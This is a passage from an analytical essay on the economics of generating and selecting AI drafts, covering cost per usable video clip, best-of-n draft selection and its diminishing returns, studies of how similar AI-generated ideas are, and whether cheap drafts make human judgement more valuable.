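People discard much of the video they generate. invideo's *What is the true cost per usable AI video clip* (2026) describes a three-minute animated episode that a team of two made with the company's software. They generated 164 clips of 15 seconds each and used 41 of them (25%), keeping an average of five seconds from each.

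The company, which sells video tools, advises generating three or four times the length of the finished video, but by its own figures the 164 clips add up to 41 minutes, almost 14 times the length of the episode. The whole project cost $950, or about 39 cents for each second generated. That is close to the list price of Google's Veo 3.1, so the figure probably leaves out most or all of the team's pay. The team still used parts of some clips that were not good enough on their own, joining the best seconds from two or more attempts to make 17 of the final shots.

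We can use these figures to apply the formula to a five-second shot. Suppose the reviewer spends a minute on each 15-second clip and accepts one in four, and the accepted clip needs half an hour more work, as the illustration did.

| Finished work | g | r | p | f | Total | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | $0.05 | $0.33 | 10% | $20 | $23.83 | 2% |
| Shot with Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 720p | $1.04 | $0.67 | 25% | $20 | $26.84 | 16% |
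| Shot with Veo 3.1, 1080p | $6.00 | $0.67 | 25% | $20 | $46.67 | 51% |

A finished minute contains 12 such shots, so it costs about $320 with Omni and $560 with Veo. Cheaper generation matters to someone using Veo, but less to someone using Omni. The previous version of Omni cost 10 cents a second at 720p, according to TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video*, and the new one costs 7 cents. That 30% price cut lowers the cost of the finished shot by only 6%.

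Acceptance rates vary widely between projects. *AI Video Goes Mainstream* reports that the studio Genre.ai generated 300 to 400 clips to get 15 good ones, or 4% to 5%, for an advertisement for Kalshi, a prediction market. The Next Web's *China built the AI content factory that Silicon Valley imagined* puts the usable share of footage for Chinese micro-dramas at over 90%. The models had improved in the meantime, but advertisers and producers of cheap serials probably also have different standards.

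Five people sorted through more than 70,000 clips in 30 days to make Coca-Cola's 2025 Christmas advertisement, according to TheWrap's *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad With 5 Specialists* (2025). If they worked eight hours every day, they had about a minute for each clip. Dataconomy reports that about 100 people worked on the advertisement in all, about as many as on the company's earlier ones without AI. They may have worked fewer hours than before, but the company did not disclose the cost.

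Micro-dramas are the opposite case. In Caixin's *How AI Took Over China's Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026), a director of animated shows says video generation makes up more than 95% of the cost of an AI drama. Contract producers had cut their prices from at least 800 yuan per finished minute to 200 yuan (about $30), close to the cost of the computing. At that price, a 100-minute drama costs 20,000 yuan, which leaves less than 1,000 yuan for everything except video generation. That would pay a graduate earning 5,000 yuan a month for at most about four working days. This is plausible, because Caixin reports that some companies finish such a drama in three to seven days and that one person can handle the whole process.

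Free generation would remove almost all of these producers' costs because they spend so little on review and repair. Some micro-dramas take longer to make. Sixth Tone describes a production system in which a second model scores each project on more than ten criteria, but teams on more demanding projects may still spend hours or days refining what the first model produced almost instantly.

### Spam and careful work

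A spammer can skip review and repair. If nobody reads an article before publishing it, r and f are almost zero and p is 100%, so the finished work costs no more than the draft. With GPT-6 Luna, a 750-word article costs 0.05 cents.

Suppose a careful publisher uses the same model. An editor earning $40 an hour spends three minutes reading each draft, accepts half of them, and spends an hour checking and rewriting each one accepted. Each finished article costs about $44, including a tenth of a cent for generation. The spammer can publish 88,000 articles for the same money.

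If the price of generation halves, the spammer can publish twice as many articles on the same budget, while the careful publisher saves a twentieth of a cent on each. Google charges $2.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, five times Luna's price. Switching from Luna would multiply the spammer's costs by five but add less than half a cent to the cost of each of the careful publisher's articles. A better model is therefore worth paying for if it saves the careful publisher's editor even a few seconds.

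Lijo's model of checking helps explain why one publisher checks and the other does not. In his example, a published mistake loses the publisher ten hours, so even a fairly reliable draft is worth checking. If the loss is 15 minutes or less, with the other figures unchanged, checking is never worth the time, even when every draft contains a mistake. A newspaper could lose readers or face a lawsuit over a false story, while an anonymous website can often ignore the error or start again under another name.

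Readers then have to sort the good from the bad. If 1,000 people each spend ten seconds discovering that an article is worthless, together they lose almost three hours. At $40 an hour, that is about $111 of their time, more than 200,000 times what the article cost to generate. The spammer bears none of this loss, and profits if the article earns more than a twentieth of a cent plus the cost of publishing it.

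## How much better the best draft gets as drafts multiply

A careful publisher pays someone to review every draft but publishes only the best one. If drafts cost almost nothing to generate, the publisher can choose from a hundred or a thousand. But each extra draft improves the best one by less, on average, than the draft before it did, so eventually reviewing another isn't worth the reviewer's time.

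### Only the best draft counts

Manufacturers want every unit to be good, but someone looking for a new idea would prefer "99 bad ideas and 1 outstanding idea" to 100 merely good ones, as Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich point out in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (2010). They treat each idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality. The quality of the chosen idea then depends on the number of draws, their average quality, how widely they vary, and how well the people choosing can recognise the best. The calculations below assume that people always recognise the best draft, and those who sometimes misjudge gain less from extra drafts.

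Variety is valuable because the searcher can discard failures. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the example of a company that can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 55 or 100, with equal odds. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. After costs and delays, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Even so, the company should try omega first, because it can stop if omega succeeds and still develop alpha if omega fails. By the same logic, an illustrator with one reliable prompt and one strange one may do better to try the strange one first.

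### The expected best of n drafts

The standard deviation measures how widely the drafts vary in quality. If quality follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about two-thirds of drafts lie within one standard deviation of the average, and about one in 44 is more than two standard deviations above it. The table shows the average quality of the best draft, assuming the drafts are independent.

| Drafts | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Gain over the row above |
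|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |

The figures for 10 and 100 come from a table of exact values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. For larger numbers, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula that matches the last two rows to within 0.01:

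expected best ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

Returns diminish mainly because each new draft is less likely to be the best so far. The second draft has a one in two chance of beating the first, and the 101st has a one in 101 chance of beating all of the previous hundred. The size of the improvement also shrinks, but more slowly. When the 11th draft is the best so far, it beats the previous best by about 0.52 standard deviations on average. When the 101st is the best so far, the average margin is about 0.36 standard deviations.

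San José State University has published a comparison of the normal distribution with one in which extreme values are far more common. In the second, the expected best grows almost in proportion to the number of draws, so the thousandth draw adds nearly as much as the tenth. Sales of books and songs might behave this way, though scores on a 100-point scale cannot. A publisher hoping for a bestseller may therefore have reason to look at more drafts than the normal distribution suggests, provided that someone can spot the bestseller among them.

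### When to stop

Suppose one standard deviation of quality is worth $100 to a client, generation is free, and a reviewer costs 33 cents a draft, as in the earlier illustration. Another draft is worth reviewing as long as

$100 × (expected best of n + 1 drafts − expected best of n drafts) > $0.33

The 11th draft adds 0.048 standard deviations, worth $4.77. The 101st adds about 36 cents and the 107th just over 33 cents, but the 108th adds slightly less than it costs to review. The reviewer should therefore stop after 107. Reviewing 1,000 drafts would cost $330 and yield a picture worth only $324 more than an average one.

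If each draft also costs 5 cents to generate, the reviewer should stop after 95. Making generation free therefore justifies only 12 more drafts and raises the client's net gain by about $5.

The reviewer can do better by deciding after each draft whether to stop. In Weitzman's model, a searcher sets a minimum standard, called the reservation price, and stops as soon as something exceeds it. The right standard is the one at which the expected gain from one more draw equals its cost. Here it is about 2.34 standard deviations above average, which roughly one draft in 102 exceeds. The average search is therefore about as long as before, but any one search might end after three drafts or take 300. The accepted draft averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.53 for the best of a fixed 107, and the net gain rises from $218 to $234. However, to set this standard, a reviewer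 must know roughly how good the drafts are and how much they vary.

The reviewer in the earlier illustration accepted one draft in ten. That would be the right cutoff if a standard deviation of quality were worth only about $8, which may be true of a picture for a newsletter. The number of drafts worth reviewing rises almost in proportion to that value. If generation is free and the number of drafts is fixed in advance, the best number is 14 when a standard deviation is worth $10, 107 at $100 and about 885 at $1,000.

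The cost of review matters just as much. Reading a novel costs $240 at $40 an hour, and a second draft raises the expected quality of the best one by 0.56 standard deviations. Even if the drafts were free to generate, a second one would be worth reading only if an improvement of one standard deviation in quality was worth more than $425.

More drafts also take time that could go to improving the best one. After 107 pictures, another half hour would let the reviewer look at 60 more, which would raise the expected best by only 0.15 standard deviations. Editing the chosen picture is a better use of that half hour if it would improve the picture by more than that. *Top-k Reading* applies similar reasoning to essayists, whose readers have time only for their best pieces. An edit matters only if it improves a piece that readers will see, and the more varied a writer's work is, the more the writer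 gains by writing new pieces instead of polishing old ones.

### When drafts share the same faults

So far, each draft has been independent of the others. In practice, if a model misunderstands a request, it may misunderstand it a hundred times. A simple way to describe this is to split the quality of each draft into a part that all the drafts share and a part of its own:

quality = average + standard deviation × (√ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × E)

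C is the part of quality that all the drafts share, which might reflect the prompt or the model's usual style, and E is the part that differs from draft to draft. Both average zero and have a standard deviation of one. The correlation in quality between any two drafts is ρ (rho), which ranges from 0 if the drafts are independent to 1 if they are all equally good.

Every draft has the same C, so choosing among them can only select the highest E. The expected gain is therefore the gain for independent drafts multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

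| Drafts | Independent | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.72 |

If the correlation between drafts is 0.5, the best of 100 is only about as good as the best of 16 independent drafts, and the best of 10,000 is about as good as the best of 187. Correlation has a smaller effect on the stopping point. With free generation and the same $100 stakes, the stopping point falls from 107 drafts to 79 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 52 at 0.8.

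Getting a new C, the part that drafts share, requires changing the prompt, the model or the person writing the request. If each of 100 drafts had its own C, the drafts would be independent again, and the best would be worth $73 more than at a correlation of 0.5. Variety could add at most that much in this example, but $73 would pay for nearly two hours of rewriting prompts at $40 an hour.

Exact duplicates reduce the gain from choosing the best draft, but less than proportionally. If a batch of 1,000 drafts contains only 50 different ones, the expected best is 2.25 standard deviations above average instead of 3.24. The client loses less than a third of the gain even though 95% of the drafts are redundant, and can reduce the reviewing by having a program remove the duplicates first.

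Most research on AI drafts measures how similar they are in meaning. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the lists. The usual score, cosine similarity, is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. This score can't be used as a value for ρ, because two similar ideas for a water bottle can differ greatly in quality, and two very different products can be equally dull.

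### Product ideas from students and GPT-4

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) measured both the quality and the similarity of ideas in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*. They used 200 ideas for physical products that college students could buy for $50 or less. American MBA students had produced these ideas in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In May 2023, the researchers gave the same task to the original March 2023 version of GPT-4. It produced 100 ideas from the instructions alone and another 100 when also given six ideas that had done well in earlier classes.

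College-age Americans then said how likely they would be to buy each product, without being told whose idea it was, and about 20 people rated each one. Average purchase intent was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's ideas from the instructions alone and 49.3% for its ideas after seeing examples. The students and GPT-4 had each contributed 200 ideas, and 35 of the 40 ideas in the top 10% came from GPT-4.

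Quality varied about as much within each GPT-4 pool as among the students' ideas, so GPT-4 did well mainly because its average was higher. The top 10% included 17.5% of GPT-4's ideas and 2.5% of the students'. If quality was normally distributed with the same spread for both, the averages were about one standard deviation apart. In the best-of-n model, a gap that size improves the best draft as much as increasing the number of drafts from 100 to about 2,600. The estimate is rough because only five student ideas reached the top 10%, but it suggests that using a better model can help far more than generating more drafts with a worse one.

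Terwiesch and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 had simply written better sales pitches. They had a slightly later version rewrite the students' ideas in GPT-4's style and recruited new raters. Purchase intent rose by 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Another group of raters judged novelty and scored the students' ideas slightly higher, at 40.6% against 36.7% and 36.1% for the two GPT-4 pools.

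The AI ideas were much more alike than the students'. The average similarity between two ideas was 0.22 for the students, 0.41 for GPT-4 given only the instructions and 0.43 for GPT-4 with examples. To rule out writing style as the cause, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite all 400 ideas in the same neutral voice, and 80% to 90% of the gap remained. They also reanalysed four datasets from three other studies, covering business ideas and standard creativity tests. The AI ideas were less diverse in every dataset, though the difference was small for GPT-3, the oldest model.

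However, GPT-4 did not obviously miss the best ideas. The further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less people wanted to buy it. When the researchers split all 400 ideas at the median for both purchase intent and novelty, the students and GPT-4 had the same number of ideas that were high in both. GPT-4 had more that were appealing but familiar, and the students had more that were novel but unappealing. The similarity of GPT-4's ideas therefore did little visible harm for someone who wants one product to sell, though it is a bigger concern for a company that wants several different products.

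### Ways to restore variety

The researchers next tried other models and other ways of prompting them. They took 100 ideas from each source and scored diversity as one minus the ideas' average similarity.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Ideas pooled from four models | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, given random student personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | 0.752 |
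| DeepSeek R1 | 0.752 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, given random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, told to draft ideas and then make them more different | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, shown a random Shakespeare sonnet | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o, plain instructions | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 of March 2023, plain instructions | 0.585 |
| Existing ideas, made "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
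| o3-mini | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

DeepSeek V3, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 0.68 and 0.70. Newer models usually produced more diverse ideas than the original GPT-4, but o3-mini, from January 2025, produced less diverse ones because it kept proposing desk organisers. The newest model in the comparison, Gemini Pro 2.0, dates from February 2025, so a buyer cannot use the ranking to choose among today's models.

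The four-model pool mixed ideas from Claude Sonnet 3.5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini Pro 2.0 and GPT-4 Turbo, and its diversity was statistically indistinguishable from that of the students' ideas. This fits the idea that each model has its own shared component, though the test measured meaning and not quality. Giving GPT-4o different personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, had a similar effect by varying its starting point. Stranger personas, including a Mars colonist and a sentient cloud, did not help further. Their ideas moved away from the students' but still clustered together.

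The two worst methods for GPT-4o are ones a user might easily choose. Asking for one idea in each of 100 fresh sessions produced the least variety, probably because the model had no access to its earlier suggestions and kept repeating the same kinds of ideas. Asking it to make ideas bolder also backfired, as many of them ended up with added scents. Girotra and colleagues found in 2010 that people's ideas were also worse, on average, when they built on earlier ideas. Revising a draft can improve it, but repeated revisions of the same draft are not independent attempts.

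These tests measured only how different the ideas were, not whether anyone would buy them, and the students' most unusual ideas had been the least appealing. More variety helps a client who wants a single winner only if it produces more excellent ideas.

In the last study, the researchers tested whether generating more ideas could make up for low diversity. For each of the 200 student ideas, they found the closest idea in a pool from GPT-4o. As the pool grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance to the closest match fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the hardest student idea to match, it fell from 0.762 to 0.711. Terwiesch and colleagues describe this as "approaching human-level coverage" and stress that the improvement had not levelled off. But ten times as many ideas reduced the average distance by only about an eighth, which looks slow. Generating more ideas is still a cheap way to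 explore if someone can sort through the results, since they put the usual cost of a human idea in a company at tens to hundreds of dollars.

### Stories that start from AI ideas

In the best-known earlier experiment, some writers could get ideas from AI, but all of them wrote their own stories. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked without AI, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people each rated six stories.

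Access to one AI-generated idea raised ratings of a story's novelty by 5.4% and its usefulness by 3.7%. Usefulness included whether a publisher might develop the story into a book. With access to up to five ideas, the gains were 8.1% for novelty and 9.0% for usefulness. Writers in the five-idea group requested 2.55 ideas on average, so some of the extra benefit may have come from choosing the best of several, but the experiment did not separate this from the benefit of having more inspiration. Writers who scored lowest on a creativity test beforehand gained the most, while the highest scorers did about equally well with or without AI.

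The stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with access to one idea and by 0.72 with access to five. These increases are small, but the scores of writers working alone spanned only 8.1 points. Doshi and Hauser call this a social dilemma because each writer gains from using AI while readers as a group get a narrower selection. A client choosing only one story doesn't face this dilemma.

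### How alike are newer models?

Pooling different models won't help much if they produce the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that they often do. In its main example, it reported that when 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor involving time, the answers formed just two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% used a river. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than the sculptor and the pickpocket, and there were many rarer comparisons, such as a glacier, a candle and a calligrapher. Some answers gave several metaphors, but of the 617 that chose one, 85.1% used a river. Schaeffer and colleagues also examined 2,150 answers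 from 43 models in the original project and found a river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The answers were therefore very repetitive, but they did not form two clusters.

The difference matters to someone generating drafts, because if the unusual metaphors never appeared, no number of attempts would produce one. With a river in 85.1% of single-metaphor answers, ten random draws from the pool have about a 20% chance of all using a river, while 100 draws would include about 15 alternatives. A user with only one model might see fewer, since Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether each model produces the same range. Time was also one of the least diverse of the 12 topics they tried, so most requests should produce more variety.

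Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute how *Artificial Hivemind* measured similarity. It treated a score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which scored about 0.11. But answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of same-prompt pairs in the original study. Some convergence remains, but it is smaller than the first comparison implied.

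Neither study had a reliable human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might also choose that comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses online but suspected that AI had written most of them. Terwiesch and colleagues avoided this problem by using student ideas from 2021. Their evidence that AI ideas are more alike than human ones is therefore stronger, but it comes from older models.

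Rewording the request changed the newer models' answers more than the ideas in them. Asking for a metaphor in the manner of a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled one measure of variety in the embeddings, and the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and the increase was not statistically significant. A fresh description of the river may be what makes one of a poet's drafts better than the rest, but an inventor who has already seen 50 desk organisers would gain little from a better description of another.

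## Whether cheap drafts make human direction more valuable

An art director who looks through a hundred drafts benefits only if the one they pick is among the best. If their ratings bore no relation to quality, the top-rated draft would be no better, on average, than the first one they saw. The argument that cheap drafts make human direction more valuable therefore assumes that directors can recognize good drafts. Economists had worked out a general version of this argument years before DALL-E 2.

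### Cheap prediction and the value of judgement

Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016) described advances in AI as a fall in the cost of prediction. Machine prediction substitutes for human prediction, as machines did for human arithmetic, so the human skill loses value. But a decision also requires someone to judge how good or bad each outcome would be. Judgement complements prediction, so demand for it rises as prediction gets cheaper. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction Machines*, give the example of a rain forecast, which doesn't help people who don't know how much they like staying dry or hate carrying an umbrella.

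Prediction here means using information you have to produce information you don't. An image model loosely fits that definition, since it uses a request to produce a picture that might match it. The client still has to decide whether they like the picture.

The same economists showed in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) that the rule has exceptions. In their model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one. Suppose a publisher can give a book a conventional cover, worth 10, or a strange one, worth 14 if readers are in the mood for it and nothing if they aren't. The odds are even, so the strange cover is worth 7 on average and the publisher chooses the conventional one. An editor may notice a hidden strength that adds 8 to the strange cover's value if readers are in the mood, or a hidden flaw that takes 8 away.

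Without a forecast, only noticing the strength changes the publisher's choice. The strength raises the strange cover's average value to 11, so the publisher switches to it and gains 1. If a reliable forecast shows that readers are in the mood for the strange cover, the publisher will choose it anyway, and noticing the strength changes nothing. Noticing the flaw now saves 4, because the publisher returns to the conventional cover instead of using a strange one worth 6. Better prediction therefore makes it more valuable to find faults and less valuable to spot hidden promise. For an editor equally good at both, better prediction raises the overall value of these skills only if the possible loss from the risky choice is more than twice the possible gain. This example meets that condition, since the possible loss is 10 and the possible gain is 4.

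Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) argue in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* that prediction and judgement are complements only as long as judgement is not too difficult. In complex settings, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgement depends heavily on whether it lets a machine make the decision alone.

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) presents a later model that is closer to creative work. In it, someone improves a piece of work step by step. The model separates three abilities: carrying out an improvement (implementation skill), seeing that something could be improved (opportunity judgement), and telling whether the result serves its purpose (payoff judgement). Human direction, as defined earlier, combines the two kinds of judgement.

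In the simplest version, a worker spots another improvement with probability γ (gamma) in each round and stops when they can't find one. If each improvement is worth M after the cost of making it, the expected value of the whole process is

value = M × γ ÷ (1 − γ)

A writer with a γ of 0.5 makes one improvement on average, and a writer with a γ of 0.9 makes nine. If a tool raises M from $10 to $20, the first writer gains $10 and the second gains $90. Opportunity judgement therefore always complements the tool in this model.

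Payoff judgement complements AI only if the tool makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and it may not, because people put in less effort when they have help. With AI, the illustrators stopped 24 minutes sooner and the quality of their work rose by a small, statistically insignificant amount, so the tool's help and the drop in effort may have nearly cancelled out. Agrawal and colleagues also note that generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgement, which weakens the case that it makes human judgement more valuable.

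The model may also explain why early studies found that AI helped weaker workers most. At first, a tool narrows the gap between workers by replacing implementation skill. As the tool improves, differences in opportunity judgement matter more, and the gap can widen again. One experiment at a university debating competition fits this account. An AI tool helped weaker debaters make clearer arguments and helped stronger ones with credibility, rhetoric and refutation.

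### What a better judge adds

Selection accuracy, the correlation between a judge's ratings of drafts and their true quality, puts a number on payoff judgement. If quality and the judge's errors are both normally distributed, a judge with selection accuracy s who picks the top-rated draft gets, on average,

expected quality of the chosen draft = s × expected best of n drafts

If a judge with an accuracy of 0.3 rates a draft one standard deviation above average, the draft's expected quality is only 0.3 standard deviations above average, because most of the high rating is error. The top rating among 1,000 drafts is typically 3.24 standard deviations above average, so the expected quality of the draft that received it is 0.97 above.

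| Drafts | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | Gain from raising s from 0.3 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.01 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.59 | 1.62 |

On average, the better judge picks a better draft from ten than the worse judge picks from 1,000, and the worse judge would need about 28,000 drafts to match that result. The last column shows that better judgment is worth more when there are more drafts to choose from. If a one-standard-deviation increase in quality is worth $100 to a client, replacing the worse judge with the better one is worth $77 with ten drafts and $162 with 1,000.

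These figures leave out the cost of review. At 33 cents a draft, reviewing 1,000 drafts isn't worthwhile for any judge. Suppose instead that each judge reviews only as many drafts as are worth the cost.

| Cost of generating a draft | Drafts reviewed, s = 0.3 | Drafts reviewed, s = 0.8 | Extra value of the better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | 1 | $0 |
| $10 | 2 | 5 | $45 |
| Nothing | about 37 | about 87 | $116 |

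When a draft costs $100, the client buys only one, so the ability to choose between drafts is worthless. Most of that ability's value appears while drafts are still fairly expensive. A fall in price from $10 to 5 cents matters a great deal, but a further fall to zero hardly matters, because reviewing a 5-cent draft already costs more than buying it.

The calculation assumes that a judge stays equally accurate however many drafts there are. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, give reasons to doubt that. Reviewing many ideas pushes people towards mental shortcuts that disfavour novel ones, and fluent AI writing can earn an idea a high score regardless of its quality. They recommend putting all ideas into a common format before scoring them. In the calculation, a judge with an accuracy of 0.8 who goes from ten drafts to 100 does worse if their accuracy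 falls below about 0.49.

Good judges can charge for this value only if they are scarce, and clients can instead average the ratings of several mediocre judges, which cancels out some of their errors. If those errors are independent, 18 people with an accuracy of 0.3 are together as accurate as one person with 0.8. At 33 cents each, they would cost about $6 a draft, which puts a high limit on what the better judge can charge. The limit would be higher if the 18 people shared the same tastes and made the same mistakes.

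### What happened when artists adopted image generators

The largest early test, *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024), covered more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing website, about 5,800 of whom were known to have adopted AI. It compared adopters with other artists before and after adoption. Adopters' output rose by 25%, and after six months viewers marked their works as favourites in 3% of views, up from 2%.

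They also measured the novelty of each work's subject separately from that of its visual style. The average work became less novel in subject, while the most novel works became even more novel, though that increase was only marginally significant. Average and peak novelty in visual style both fell.

Producing 25% more work should raise an artist's peak only slightly, since going from 100 works to 125 lifts the expected best by 0.08 standard deviations. Because the average fell at the same time, some adopters were probably also trying a wider range of subjects.

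Zhou and Lee conclude that coming up with ideas and filtering the results are likely to be necessary skills with these tools. Adopters who explored more novel subjects tended to get more favourites, which fits that conclusion but is only a correlation. The study covered the pictures artists chose to post and not the drafts they threw away, so it does not show how much of the rise in favourites came from good selection and how much from a tool that makes attractive pictures. Favourites also became more evenly spread among adopters than among other users, whereas one might have expected the opposite if the tools had mainly rewarded a rare talent for direction.

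Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, asked who was producing the novel work. They followed 31,076 digital artists from August 2021 to December 2023, reduced each picture to a text description of its subject, and represented each subject as a point in a mathematical space. They then drew the tightest boundary around each month's points and counted a picture as novel if its point was at a corner of that boundary.

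Among people who later adopted AI, the top 10% of contributors made nearly 35% of the group's novel works before AI. Their share grew after Midjourney appeared in February 2022, then began to fall when Stable Diffusion 1.5, which anyone could download and modify, came out that October. By the end of 2023 it was about 23%, while the top 10% of non-adopters still made more than 30% of their group's novel works. The researchers call the top 20% "masterminds" and the rest a "hive mind", whose novel works seem to be mostly one-off discoveries.

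Zhou and colleagues then estimated that AI users would have made about 2.1% fewer novel works than non-adopters if they had posted no more pictures. With their actual output, they made about 2.2% more. The whole advantage came from volume, as each AI-assisted picture was slightly less likely to be novel. The researchers found no evidence that people and models together reached new ideas at a higher rate.

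This counts against the strongest version of the complement argument, in which working with a model improves a person's ideas. A weaker version still holds, in which a tool makes someone with many ideas and little time more productive by carrying out more of them, even if no single idea improves. The masterminds made 4.4 times as many works as the others and gained more from the extra volume.

However, the measure captures novelty but not value, so a dull picture of an unheard-of subject scores higher than a brilliant portrait. The authors acknowledge that Picasso's combination of Western and African art might not have registered as novel. The site also caters to hobbyists, who have no client to reject their weaker pictures.

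### Experiments on who should lead

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, varied how much direction people gave. They asked 486 adults in Britain to think of new uses for car parts such as cameras, sensors and speakers. One group worked alone and another could chat freely with GPT-4.1. In a model-led group, each person wrote an idea of up to ten words, which the model rewrote and expanded. In two human-led groups, people developed the ideas themselves, with suggestions from the model in one group and analogies and questions from it in the other. Four people who worked in innovation at a large carmaker rated the ideas.

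| How people worked | Quality compared with working alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Model rewrites the person's idea | +0.55 |
| Model offers analogies and asks questions | +0.36 |
| Model offers suggestions | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Free chat | +0.02 (not significant) |

People in the model-led group produced the best ideas and did the least work. In a sample of 20 conversations from each AI group, 90% of people in the model-led group accepted the rewrite without developing it further. People in that group also found the task much less demanding than those who answered questions. A company that wants one good idea might reasonably let the model lead.

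Human direction increased variety, with the question group's ideas 0.76 standard deviations more diverse than the model-led group's. People in the question group also felt more strongly that the ideas were their own. Answering questions moved people away from the typical first idea, while the model's rewrites moved them towards it. A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, led to the same conclusions. As with GPT-4's product ideas, variety matters most to a company building a range of products, so human direction is probably worth more to such a company than to one looking for a single best idea.

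Even the model-led group started from a human idea, which may matter. In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, adding a person's idea to an otherwise basic prompt brought the creativity of AI images close to that of non-artists' pictures. Stable Diffusion is now an old model, and a current one might depend less on human ideas.

How people use a draft also depends on what they are paid for. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two randomised trials, one in which 200 people wrote short stories and one in which 400 people wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. Half of the participants could use an AI assistant. Separately, half could earn a bonus for being among the most original, and the other half for meeting a standard of technical quality.

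Most people with AI asked for at least one complete draft, and these first drafts were very alike. Many of the stories began with the narrator waking up. After people edited them, the drafts were much more varied, though still less so than the work of people writing alone. In the camera study, people with AI who could earn the originality bonus wrote more diverse pitches than those paid for technical quality, on six of seven measures of meaning and style. In the smaller story study, the difference was mostly in the same direction but was not significant.

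The extra variety seems to have come from people's own editing. In the camera study, the originality bonus hardly changed how much effort people put into their prompts, but 67% of a typical pitch matched the AI's wording, compared with 87% under the quality bonus. Pitches written for the originality bonus scored slightly lower on technical quality. Clients who want original work may therefore have to pay for originality specifically, because people paid only for competent work have little reason to change the AI's draft.

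### When machines do the judging

If a model can choose between drafts as well as a person can, cheap drafts make judgement more valuable without raising the pay of the people who exercise it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb saw this possibility in 2018. Each time a person overrules a machine, its developers gain another example of human judgement to train it on. Agrawal and colleagues thought that rare events and privacy would limit how much a machine could learn this way, and that workers might sabotage the training of their own replacements.

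In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) considers what happens if evaluation becomes as cheap as production. The title refers to Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI sells for fast, structured decisions such as scoring and ranking. Jev is named after William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist associated with the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Hill suggests that the same could happen with evaluation. A company that used to check a tenth of its transactions could check all of them, and score a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three.

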